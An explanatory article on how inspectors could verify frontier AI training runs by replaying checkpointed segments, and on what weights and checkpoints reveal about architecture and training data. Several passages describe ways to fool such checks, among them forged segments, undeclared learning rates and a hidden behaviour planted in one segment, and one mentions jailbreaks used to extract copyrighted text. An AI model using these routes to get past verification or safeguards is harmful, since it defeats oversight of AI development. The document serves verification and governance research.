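# What an inspector learns by re-executing a segment of a frontier AI training run

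## What does an inspector do when re-running part of a training run?

Re-executing part of a training run is a proposed way to check how a developer (a company or state laboratory) built a large AI model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data and settings. An inspector, who might work for a regulator, a foreign government or an international body, later loads one of the saved copies, uses the record to repeat the next short stretch of training, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two agree, that is evidence that the record is true for that stretch. Researchers in machine-learning security published the technique in 2021, and since about 2023 writers on AI governance have proposed using it to enforce rules on frontier runs, the very large ones that produce the most capable models. So far it exists only as designs and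 some experiments on small models.

### A single training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities are useless. Training improves the probabilities through a long series of small corrections to the weights. Each correction is called a step.

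In each step the training program draws a batch, a small portion of the training data, and runs the model on it. It then computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the words that really came next a low probability. From the loss it works out the gradient, which holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Then it makes the update, moving every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

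W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L_{i−1}

where W_{i−1} stands for the weights before the step, ∇L_{i−1} for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η for the learning rate, a setting that fixes how far the weights move. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.480.

Large runs rarely use the rule in that bare form. Their update rule, the optimizer, usually keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, so each correction depends on recent history as well as the current batch. These averages are the optimizer state. Together with the weights, they make up the training state, which is everything a step inherits from earlier steps. Each step also uses the batch, settings such as the learning rate, and the step function, which is the computation itself (the model's architecture, the loss and the update rule).

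A replay can begin in the middle of a run. Anyone who has the training state at step 40,000, along with the batches, settings and step function for the steps that follow, can continue the run without knowing anything about the first 40,000 steps. Developers commonly save the model during training anyway, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The steps between two checkpoints form a training segment. The replay package is all the information needed to replay one segment, from a short settings file to checkpoints that can be terabytes in size.

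### Why check a run, and why only a sample of it

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts from the problem that a data centre training a useful model looks the same from the outside as one training a model for criminals. The two runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. The rules Shavit thinks governments might want to enforce all depend on facts about the run itself. They might cap the total computation, forbid certain training data (code for exploiting software flaws, for instance), limit the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, or require approval above some score on a test of capabilities. He has in mind both regulators who oversee companies on their own territory and states that check one another under an agreement, where the inspected party may be able to use government hackers.

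Much of the later work deals with verification between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a case in which the United States and China each want to know whether the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. One method they describe is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector confirms the entries, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then shows that the chip-hours not covered by those entries are too few for a forbidden run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the same two countries, to limit the scale of training, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

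A replay can support only part of such a case because it tests a run the developer has declared and cannot reveal any the developer has hidden. Shavit therefore combines replay with activity logs on the chips and a directory of chip owners.

An inspector replays only a segment of the run, starting from a declared checkpoint, because repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original. A government that routinely repeated entire runs would have to spend as much on audits as every AI developer combined, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). A full repeat would also tend to fail even when the developer is honest, because tiny differences in how chips carry out arithmetic accumulate and make two complete runs from the same record drift apart. When the inspector replays a segment, drift can build up only within that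 segment.

Replaying a random sample of segments is likely to catch a developer who falsified many of them but can easily miss one who falsified only a few. Suppose a replay always exposes a false segment and the developer cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose. If a fifth of the segments are false, ten random replays have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance, about 89%, of catching at least one. If only one in a hundred is false, ten replays have about a 10% chance, and the inspector needs roughly 230 to reach 90%.

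### The proof-of-learning procedure

Jia and colleagues wanted a model's owner to be able to prove ownership after a theft, and a customer who outsources training to be able to check that the contractor did the work. They did not have treaties in mind. The cheater they worried about has the finished weights but not the training history that produced them. They argue that inverting gradient descent to fabricate that history takes at least as much work as training.

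The developer's part is mostly record-keeping. It saves the weights every *k* steps and, for every step, records which data items went into the batch, a hash of those items (a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them), and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the record so that only the inspector can open it, and signs it. It can also have the record timestamped, so that a thief can't copy it and claim to have published first.

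The inspector first checks the initial weights, which must either pass a statistical test for having come from the declared random distribution or come from an earlier model with its own record. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. The inspector then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the segments with the largest movement within every epoch (one full pass through the data). For each of these segments, the inspector obtains the data, checks them against the hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint, performs the *k* updates, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between the two is within a tolerance fixed beforehand. If any segment fails, the inspector rejects the whole record.

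Jia and colleagues choose the largest updates to re-run because honest updates tend to be small, while a forged history is likely to contain a large jump. This rule is predictable, so a forger can try to keep the updates in the false segments small.

A developer with private training data can withhold it until the inspector asks for particular batches. If the inspector replays *Q* segments of *k* steps in each epoch of *S* steps, the developer reveals an expected share of 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the dataset over *E* epochs. With 10,000 steps per epoch and five replays of 100 steps in each, that share is 5% for a one-epoch run and about 40% for a ten-epoch run. The inspector sees the weights at every saved checkpoint, however, because the inspector decrypts the record containing them at the start, so the encryption protects the weights only from outsiders.

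Jia and colleagues found in their experiments that the procedure tolerated differences in hardware and software, but later attacks exposed weaknesses in its security. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers forged training data that steer a replay from one invented checkpoint to the next, or falsified a modest fraction of the checkpoints and relied on the inspector having enough computation to replay only a few segments. They propose an additional test that needs less computation and can cover every segment. A model fits the data it has just trained on slightly better than data it has never seen, so the inspector can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the declared batches. They found the effect in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available language models that are tiny by current standards, and the test could add as little as 1.3% to the original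 computation. Replay remains the reference test for any segment that looks suspicious. They do not claim that the combination is provably secure.

### From "somebody did the work" to "this is the run that took place"

Shavit uses the same procedure to answer a different question. The developer must keep what he calls a training transcript, T = {M, D, W}. M holds the settings needed to reproduce the run, including the random seed, the loss function and the hyperparameters (values such as the learning rate, which the developer chooses and training does not adjust). D is the training data as an ordered sequence of batches. W is the series of checkpoints. Shavit adds in a footnote that these should include the optimizer state when the developer uses an optimizer that keeps running averages, such as Adam.

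The cheat is now the developer, who knows the true training history and wants to hand in a different one. A dishonest developer is harder to stop than a thief. Proof-of-learning deters a thief if forging a record costs more than honest training, but a state that wants to hide a forbidden run might willingly pay double. The inspector therefore has to establish that the transcript is the original one, or very close to it. Shavit calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and proposes checking the transcript against physical evidence. Firmware on the chips would save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

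The crudest spoof, or false training record, would be to claim that the logged weights were the random starting point, before any training. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to generate their starting weights from a known pseudorandom generator and a short seed, which the inspector can run again. He also suggests that developers publish a commitment to their data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows what weights the run will produce and so nobody can tailor a false record to them. He sees no obvious way to extend this to forms of reinforcement learning in which the data are generated during the run. By his account, nobody had yet found a secure and efficient protocol for the whole problem.

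### Learning the verdict, or learning the contents

Two 2023 works that Shavit wrote or co-wrote differ on whether the inspector may look inside the transcript. Choi, Shavit and colleagues assume that the inspector can have the training data and the weights and will keep them secret, and they leave confidentiality to future work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit expects developers to refuse to share these, and he wants a check that never shows the inspector the raw data.

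His arrangement relies on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. At first, the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later the developer loads the real M, D and W into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the chosen segments, and reports whether both tests succeeded. The inspector can then run agreed programs on the same cluster, for instance to measure the finished model's score on a benchmark, and receive the results.

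An inspector can learn either the contents of the replay package or only the verdict. Choi and colleagues assume the first, in which case the inspector could in principle read the data, study the settings or run the model. Under Shavit's arrangement, the inspector learns only whether the hashes matched, whether the replay succeeded and whether the run kept the rule. The computation is the same either way, and in both cases some machine has to hold the full package. What stays hidden from the inspector therefore depends on how well that machine protects the package, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A statement that replay "exposes" the weights may mean that a sealed machine processes them or that a foreign official has a copy, which are very different losses for the developer.

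The history of arms control is a warning against asking for too much access. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a commentary from August 2026, cites the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, which led to a treaty that left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification. Recent technical designs accordingly aim to give the inspector a verdict rather than broad access. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), the developer commits to the evidence and keeps the originals. The inspector can later demand that a random part of the evidence go into a secure environment, and gets back only a disclosure in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

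### No known inspection so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a replay inspection of a frontier run under a treaty. The United States and China have announced more modest steps. After a September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). In late November they reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

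The tools are not ready either. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Checks on training may also not be the first to be adopted. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in a simpler goal, confirming that chips run only permitted models and do no training. She considers checks on training arguably harder technically, but they would allow some training to continue.

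## What must the replay package contain for the result to match?

Whether an inspector or a sealed machine holds the replay package, it has to cover everything that influences the training state during the chosen segment. To see what that includes, write one training step as a function and go through its inputs:

(W_{t+1}, O_{t+1}) = F_E(W_t, O_t, B_t, h_t, r_t)

W_t and O_t are the weights and optimizer state before the step, B_t is the batch, h_t are the settings for that step, r_t are any random numbers the step uses, and F is the step function. The subscript E is the numerical environment, which consists of the chips, the kernels (low-level programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) and the parallel layout (how the developer divides the model, the data and the summing of gradients among the chips).

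Earlier steps affect later ones only through W_t and O_t, which is why Jia and colleagues call training a Markov process. They model noise from hardware and low-level software as a random term z_t in every step, rather than listing the numerical environment as an input. An inspector can either have the package specify the environment closely enough to remove this noise, or leave the environment partly open and accept small differences in the result.

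### What goes wrong without each input

Without the starting weights, the replay has nothing to continue from. The optimizer state is easier to overlook, because a training program will run without it and simply produce the wrong result. Adam, for example, keeps two averages for every weight: m, of past gradients, and v, of their squares. With g for the current gradient and typical settings, a step is

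m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

W ← W − η m / √v

apart from small corrections. Suppose that for one weight m is 0.02 and v is 0.0004, and the next batch gives a gradient of −0.02. The original run changes m to 0.016 and lowers the weight by 0.8η. An inspector who starts with empty averages has only the current gradient to work with, and Adam then raises the same weight by η. The replay builds up new averages as it goes on, but slowly. After 1,000 steps, the starting value of v still counts for 37% of its weight in the original run's average (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Some simpler update rules keep no averages, and *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee re-runs part of a provider's training, accordingly leaves the optimizer state empty for them.

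The batches have to come in their original order because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. For example, suppose a model has a single weight W that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two batches with gradients W − 1 and W − 2. Training in that order moves W to 0.1 and then 0.29. The reverse order moves it to 0.2 and then 0.28. In a real run, such differences build up over later steps.

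The developer can write down the order of the data or generate it from a seed, a short number from which a pseudorandom generator always produces the same sequence. Choi and colleagues propose computing the seed from hashes of all the data items plus a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Changing one bit of one item reshuffles the whole dataset, which makes it hard to design false data that push the weights in a chosen direction. To recompute the seed, an inspector needs the hashes of the entire dataset but not the data itself.

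Small experiments show that a replay with the wrong data fails clearly. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model with at most about 500,000 weights, one to tell cats from dogs, one to recognise signals in particle-physics data and one to reconstruct images of handwritten digits. In some runs, a simulated cheat corrupted at least a tenth of the training examples but claimed to have used the clean data. The inspector re-ran ten randomly chosen 50-step segments with the clean data, and every corrupted run failed the check.

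They also tampered with the step function. Before each update, the cheat reversed the sign of randomly chosen gradient entries, a tenth of them in the mildest version. All of these runs also failed replay with the declared update rule. Both kinds of tampering were easy to catch because they affected every step. If the cheat had altered only one segment, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, ten draws would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including it.

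A replay with a wrong setting still runs, but the weights move too far, too little or in a slightly different direction. The package needs the settings used at each step of the segment, including any changes staff made by hand during the run. Choi and colleagues mention that a developer might train for a while at a lower learning rate than the declared one, so that an update that would otherwise look suspiciously large looks normal. They leave open whether this would work without harming the model. A replay at the declared rate would move the weights further than the original training did, so it would expose the false rate if the inspector's margin were narrow enough.

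Many training programs also use random numbers within each step, for example to switch off a random part of the network (dropout) or to flip and crop images. The starting seed alone may not be enough to replay from step 40,000. The inspector needs the random number generator's state at that step, or a generator that calculates its output directly from the seed and the step number. Nguyen and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator they use to alter images with every checkpoint.

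A replay in the wrong numerical environment usually gives a slightly different result, because rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions. *OVIG* attributes the small differences between honest parties to devices, kernels, the order in which chips combine partial sums, and other variations in the arithmetic. A different parallel layout can cause a larger error. If the training program hands out data chip by chip, a cluster with a different number of chips may put different items in a batch. Open-1B, a small language model whose entire training anyone can re-run, avoided this with a data loader that keeps the batch order the same on any cluster (*OPEN-1B*, 2026).

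*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which uses exact replay to remove chosen data from a trained model, is an example of careful record-keeping. Each run stores the full configuration, a snapshot of the software environment, details of the GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training), and hashes of the token files, the weights and the optimizer state. The program refers to outside code by fixed version identifiers and will not run if one of them has changed. The experiments do not settle whether the method stays exact when several GPUs share the training, as they do in any frontier run.

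### Linking the package to the declared run

A matching replay is weak evidence if the developer could choose the inputs afterwards. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and tests what happens when the links between the package and the sealed record are removed one at a time. If the record did not identify the original model, a contractor could start from a different one undetected. If it did not specify the batches, the contractor could train on other data, and if it did not specify the checkpoints, the contractor could forge one.

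The package needs a commitment for each item, and the developer has to publish these before learning which segments the inspector will choose. The commitments take up little space, since a typical hash is 32 bytes however large the file. *Unlearning at Scale* cautions that hashes reveal a changed file only if the recorded hashes are trustworthy. They give no protection against an operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash.

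Nguyen and colleagues found a related gap in their own protocol. It doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run, so a cheat could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. Comparing hashes would close the gap by checking that the end of each segment is identical to the start of the next and that the last checkpoint is the model the developer declares. If the update rule keeps averages, the hashes must cover the optimizer state as well as the weights. Otherwise, a developer could pass one replay honestly and begin the next segment with altered averages.

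### Bitwise match and tolerance match

A bitwise match means the replay result is identical to the declared one in every bit. The inspector can test for it with a hash, without a copy of the later checkpoint. Because any difference counts as a failure, a developer can't hide a small alteration within a tolerance. But either every detail of the environment that affects rounding must be the same, or the kernels must be written to give the same result on different hardware.

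The developers of Open-1B wrote a library of special kernels that give identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. With it, a single device can compute, one after another, the sums that a cluster's chips exchanged during training. They report that every operation from the random starting weights to the final checkpoint is reproducible bit for bit, and they have released a tool that re-runs any step on consumer hardware. The library's matrix multiplications run several times slower than the same model's would in standard software. That slowdown comes from both exact reproducibility and an unusual number format, 8-bit integers, so it does not show how much bitwise matching would slow a developer who replays on the same type of chip with ordinary formats.

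*ReplayAudit* tested larger models, but only in fine-tuning. It ran 300 training steps three times each on a 7-billion-weight and an 8-billion-weight model, plus 300 steps on a 14-billion-weight model. All 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. On the two smaller models, the reproducible arithmetic changed the accuracy of next-word prediction by at most 0.011 percentage points. The largest run fitted in 64.1 GiB of memory, but 14 billion weights with two Adam averages would take 168 GB at 4 bytes per number. The run must therefore have used fewer bytes per number, trained only part of the model or kept some of the state elsewhere, so it is a weaker test of full-scale training than the model's size suggests.

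Under a tolerance match, the inspector accepts any result within an agreed distance of the declared one, so the developer's and inspector's environments can differ somewhat. But the inspector's machine needs the whole later checkpoint, not just its hash. Changing one bit of a checkpoint changes its hash completely, so comparing hashes can't show how far apart two checkpoints are.

Choi and colleagues define the tolerance with a normalised reproduction error. Let W_{i−1} and W_i be the declared checkpoints at the start and end of segment i, and Ŵ_i the weights that a replay from W_{i−1} produces. The segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible if

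Pr( ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [ (‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖) / 2 ] < ε ) > 1 − δ

The double bars denote straight-line distance over all the weights. The numerator is the gap between the replay and the declared checkpoint. The denominator is the average distance of the two from their common starting point, so the fraction measures the gap as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment. The probability is over hardware noise.

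ε is the largest error the inspector will accept, and δ is the largest share of honest replays that may exceed it. A larger ε reduces false accusations but makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose the declared weights moved a distance of 100 and the replay went 10% further in the same direction, as it might if the developer had secretly used a lower learning rate. The error is 10 divided by 105, or about 0.095. If the developer invented a segment and declared the same weights at both ends, the error is 2, the maximum.

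### How far honest replays drift

Published measurements of honest drift are few and come from small models. In the earliest, Jia and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-20 and expressed the error as a share of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the complete run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and batch order, gave 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. The software's reproducible mode reduced the error over the complete run only to 0.569, while slowing training considerably and lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the error on a larger classifier, ResNet-50.

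These numbers cannot be used as ε in the formula above, because the formula divides by the movement within one segment, while Jia and colleagues' scale is the distance between two independently trained models. That distance is much larger than the movement in a short segment, so an error that looks tiny on their scale may be a noticeable share of one step's movement. Choi and colleagues replayed segments of GPT-2 training and graphed the errors next to those for segments with undeclared extra data, but they do not give the numerical values.

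Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance that the replay moved, which is close to Choi and colleagues' measure. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in honest replays of the inspector's own training run. For the cat-and-dog classifier, whose GPU kernels do not give exactly the same results each time, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. The largest honest error was therefore about 0.005 in the steadiest run and 0.084 in the noisiest, over segments of only 50 steps. Even with the tenfold margin, the replay test wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of this model.

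A loose tolerance also let a cheat through. One simulated developer stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps and declared the weights from that point as the result. The replay error was 0.58 and the tolerance for that run was 0.65, so the segment passed. A wholly invented segment would have had an error of 1, which was above every tolerance in the study.

We don't know how these results carry over to a frontier run. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require the developer to save checkpoints more often. Jia and colleagues found that when checkpoints were saved about once per epoch, or every 390 steps, the error from re-executing a segment was well below the error from re-executing the complete run. No comparable figure exists for a model with hundreds of billions of weights spread over thousands of chips.

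### The size of a package

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights takes 4 TB to store at 4 bytes per weight, and Adam's two averages take another 8 TB. Training text is stored as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as whole numbers. At 3 bytes per token, a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 48 MB, and the 1,000 batches in a 1,000-step segment take about 48 GB. Two bytes per token would be too few for many models, because 2 bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens.

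The table also gives sizes for two real runs. The GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues had 124 million weights, 491,520 tokens per batch and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The other run is Open-1B, whose developers released checkpoints every 100 steps. The sizes for both are calculated from the same byte counts, assuming that the runs used Adam and that Open-1B has the one billion weights its name implies.

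| Item | Hypothetical model, 1,000 steps | GPT-2 run, 1,000 steps | Open-1B, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 4 TB | 0.5 GB | 4 GB |
| Two Adam averages | 8 TB | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| Batches in order | 48 GB | 1.5 GB | part of the public dataset |
| Settings and seeds | kilobytes | kilobytes | kilobytes |
| Step function and kernels | megabytes | megabytes | public training code, proprietary kernel library |
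| Later checkpoint | 32 bytes (bitwise match) or 4 TB of weights (tolerance match) | 0.5 GB (tolerance match) | 32 bytes (bitwise match) |

For the hypothetical model, the training state makes up more than 99% of a package meant for a bitwise match. The segment would have to run for 250,000 steps before the batches took up as much space. In the GPT-2 run, the training state and the batches are about the same size because the batch is much larger relative to the model. Very small files can still be among the most sensitive items, and several of the following sections cover such files.

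The 12 TB figure is illustrative and depends on how the developer stores the numbers. With an update rule that keeps no averages, the checkpoint would hold only the 4 TB of weights. Jia and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints with 2-byte instead of 4-byte numbers, which halves their size. If the run itself used 4-byte numbers, this rounding rules out a bitwise match because the replay would not start from the exact weights.

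Copying a 12 TB package over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two hours and forty minutes, which is manageable. Storage is a bigger burden, because the developer doesn't know in advance which segments the inspector will want. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would produce about 1.2 petabytes of training states.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce this burden with a rolling procedure. At the end of each epoch, the developer publishes a commitment to that epoch's checkpoints. A random draw then picks the segments to check, and the developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. In their tests this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They acknowledge that if the inspector will check ten segments in total, a developer who has already seen ten draws can invent the rest of the run without risk of detection. They suggest, but have not yet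 tested, deciding independently for each segment whether to check it, so that the developer cannot predict later draws from earlier ones.

### What a replay does not need

The replay needs the values in the package, but not the research that led to them. Frontier developers spend much of their effort on that research, which doesn't appear separately in the step equation. They try designs that fail, run scaling studies (series of smaller training runs that help predict how a larger model will perform), and argue about why one learning rate is better than another. In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, a scientist can explore as many configurations as they like without recording any of them, then post a complete description of one candidate run before training it. The inspector checks that the run followed the description, not how the scientist arrived at it.

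The replay package can also leave out the code that collects, filters and mixes the training data, because a replay uses the batches that code has already produced. It doesn't need the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, because the step function works on token numbers. An inspector who wants to read the batches as text, for instance to look for forbidden material, does need the tokenizer. Processing that takes place during training, such as random cropping of images, is an exception. The developer has to provide either the cropping code and its random state or the cropped images.

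A replay also does not require the data from other segments, the learning rates for the rest of the run, or the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. If the segment is 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, the inspector's machine handles 1% of the batches and 1% of the learning-rate schedule. But it receives the complete weights from the start of the segment, which reflect everything the model had learned from earlier batches.

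The inspector may need more than this to enforce a particular rule. A cap on total computation, one of the rules Shavit has in mind, applies to the entire run, so to check it an inspector also needs the developer's declaration of how many steps the run had and what happened in each.

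## What do the weights and the optimizer state reveal?

The weights and the optimizer state make up almost all of a replay package by size. Anyone can use the weights, because they are a working model, but the optimizer state is useful only to someone who wants to continue the training.

### A checkpoint is a working model

Anyone who has a checkpoint's weights and the code for the architecture can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge, fine-tune it for a purpose the developer would refuse, or train it further. An inspector who kept a copy could do any of this years after the inspection.

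A checkpoint from the main stage of training is usually a base model. It has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, so its holder has no refusals to get around. Some safeguards may already be in place, however. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which describes the company's open-weight models, reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. A checkpoint from such a run would keep the benefit of the filter until someone trained it on the missing material.

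The quality of the model in a checkpoint depends on which segment the inspector draws. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the inspector picks ten at random. On average, the latest of the ten will start about nine-tenths of the way through the run, and there is roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one falls in the final tenth. An inspector who receives the checkpoints themselves will therefore usually get something close to the finished base model.

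The file also reveals most of the architecture. It stores the weights as tensors, which are named blocks of numbers. The names usually show how many layers there are and what each one does, and the shapes show how large the layers are. For example, an input table with 200,000 rows and 8,000 columns means that the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and represents each one with 8,000 numbers. Renaming the tensors would not hide much, because their shapes would stay the same.

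The shapes of the weight matrices do not reveal every design choice. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) includes a test of what Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can work out from part of a small network without running it. The network's attention layers, which let it draw on earlier text, use 384-by-384 matrices divided among six heads of 64. Twelve heads of 32 would need matrices of the same size, and the researchers told Claude the number of heads. The weights also only partly reveal how a model represents position. Raschka explains in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that the original GPT design had a learned vector for each position in the text, which would appear in the file as weights. The newer design calculates positions by a formula, so the file shows only that the learned vectors are missing.

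### Training data in a single set of weights

Language models memorise some of their training text, and this is easy to measure with access to the weights. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. They moved a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the individual token probabilities, so even at 90% per token it is only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

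Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, made by Meta, had memorised a few almost completely, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. Because the book is already published, this result mainly shows an inspector that the developer trained on it, which could matter in a copyright case. Extracting a book does not always require the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the extraction of long stretches of copyrighted books from four commercial models, although two of them first needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals.

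The data for the later stage of training are more sensitive, because developers select them carefully to improve particular skills. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a simple way to extract them. They worked mainly with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, and gave it only the opening of a chat, up to the marker that begins a user's turn. That marker normally appears only in the later stage of training. The model then wrote a user's question and an answer, often very close to a real training example. By comparing meaning instead of spelling, they found at least ten times as many matches.

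The researchers then collected about 930,000 such examples, cleaned them up with another AI model, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model. The fine-tuned model scored 78% on school maths problems, against 74% for a model fine-tuned on the original data. It did worse on harder maths (17% against 21%) and much worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). The method should not work on a checkpoint from before the chat stage, but an inspector who replayed one of the last fine-tuning segments would have a suitable model.

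Individual weights can also point to a data source. In its description of gpt-oss, OpenAI says only that the pretraining text ran to trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights, and training changes the length of that row. In gpt-oss, some of the longest rows outside English belong to Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites. OpenAI's models can translate some of these phrases, which suggests that they appeared in the training text. The phrases that the models recognise also tend to get more search hits on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they appear in spam pages and lists of blocked words (the rank correlation is about 0.45). This is only a hint about the source, since phrases that are common on GitHub may be common elsewhere too.

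An inspector who knows the optimizer's settings could roughly check the declared number of steps using the embedding rows for tokens that never occur in the data. Many optimizers shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. If nothing else changes a row, its length depends on how many steps the run has taken. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the row's length by 0.99999, leaving 37% of the original length after 100,000 steps.

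### What two checkpoints show about the data between them

An inspector who replays a segment loads the earlier checkpoint and computes the later one, and so ends up with both sets of weights, even if the developer supplied only a hash of the later one. The difference between them is the sum of all the updates in the segment, and those updates came from the segment's data.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, compared the probabilities that an older model M and an updated model M′ give to the same text. For a sequence of tokens t₁ … tₙ, they add up the increases:

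DS = Σᵢ [ M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

A high score means the update made the sequence much more likely, so the sequence may have been in the new data. To find high-scoring sequences, the search builds them one token at a time and keeps only the best candidates at each length.

In one test, researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. When the researchers searched for phrases starting with "Turkey", it ranked second using both models, but was not in the first 10,000 results using the updated model alone. Mixing harmless data into the update did not reliably hide the sensitive part.

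Another approach uses the difference in weights to look for substitute data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on 10,000 examples to sort news articles into four topics. They then worked only from the weights before and after fine-tuning. For every passage in a pool of Wikipedia text, they had the fine-tuned model choose a topic and calculated the gradient. They selected 1,000 passages whose gradients together would move the weights in the direction they had actually moved.

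A new model trained on the selected passages sorted news with 80% accuracy. Randomly chosen passages gave 66% and the original data 88%. The method was weaker on film reviews, where it raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, compared with 81% for the original data. The selected passages came from Wikipedia and the original data were news, so the method found a workable substitute for the original articles but did not recover them.

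A rival might care more about the proportions of the data than about individual documents, since a good mixture of sources can make training more efficient. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such proportions from a model's weights. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2 small, on 40 mixtures from each of four datasets, treating each category (such as sports or business news) as a separate source. They then estimated each category's share from the weights before and after fine-tuning, plus labelled examples from the same datasets. Their best estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares.

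Huang and colleagues also tested whether real checkpoints from the middle of training would work better than the artificial ones they had made by averaging the two endpoints in different proportions. With the real checkpoints, the error rose to 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2. They suggest that the real path is noisier. So, at least with this method, a series of checkpoints does not automatically give a better estimate of the data mixture.

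Two checkpoints can also help to test a guess about the training data. Someone who suspected that a developer had used a particular archive could compare how well the model predicts that archive before and after a segment. The result would be meaningful for a large collection but weak for a single document. The comparison relies on the model fitting recent training data slightly better, an effect that Choi and colleagues use to check declared batches. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. In their tests it became clearer as models grew from 70 million to 1 billion weights, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The comparison would miss secretly added data that nobody thought to check for.

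All these experiments are small compared with a frontier run. A 1,000-step segment of the hypothetical 1-trillion-weight model in the previous section uses 16 billion tokens, mostly from the same mixture as the steps before it. The newsgroup messages were easier to find because their subject was new to the model. A comparison of frontier checkpoints would probably reveal unusual or heavily repeated text and perhaps some shift in the mixture, but not most of the documents.

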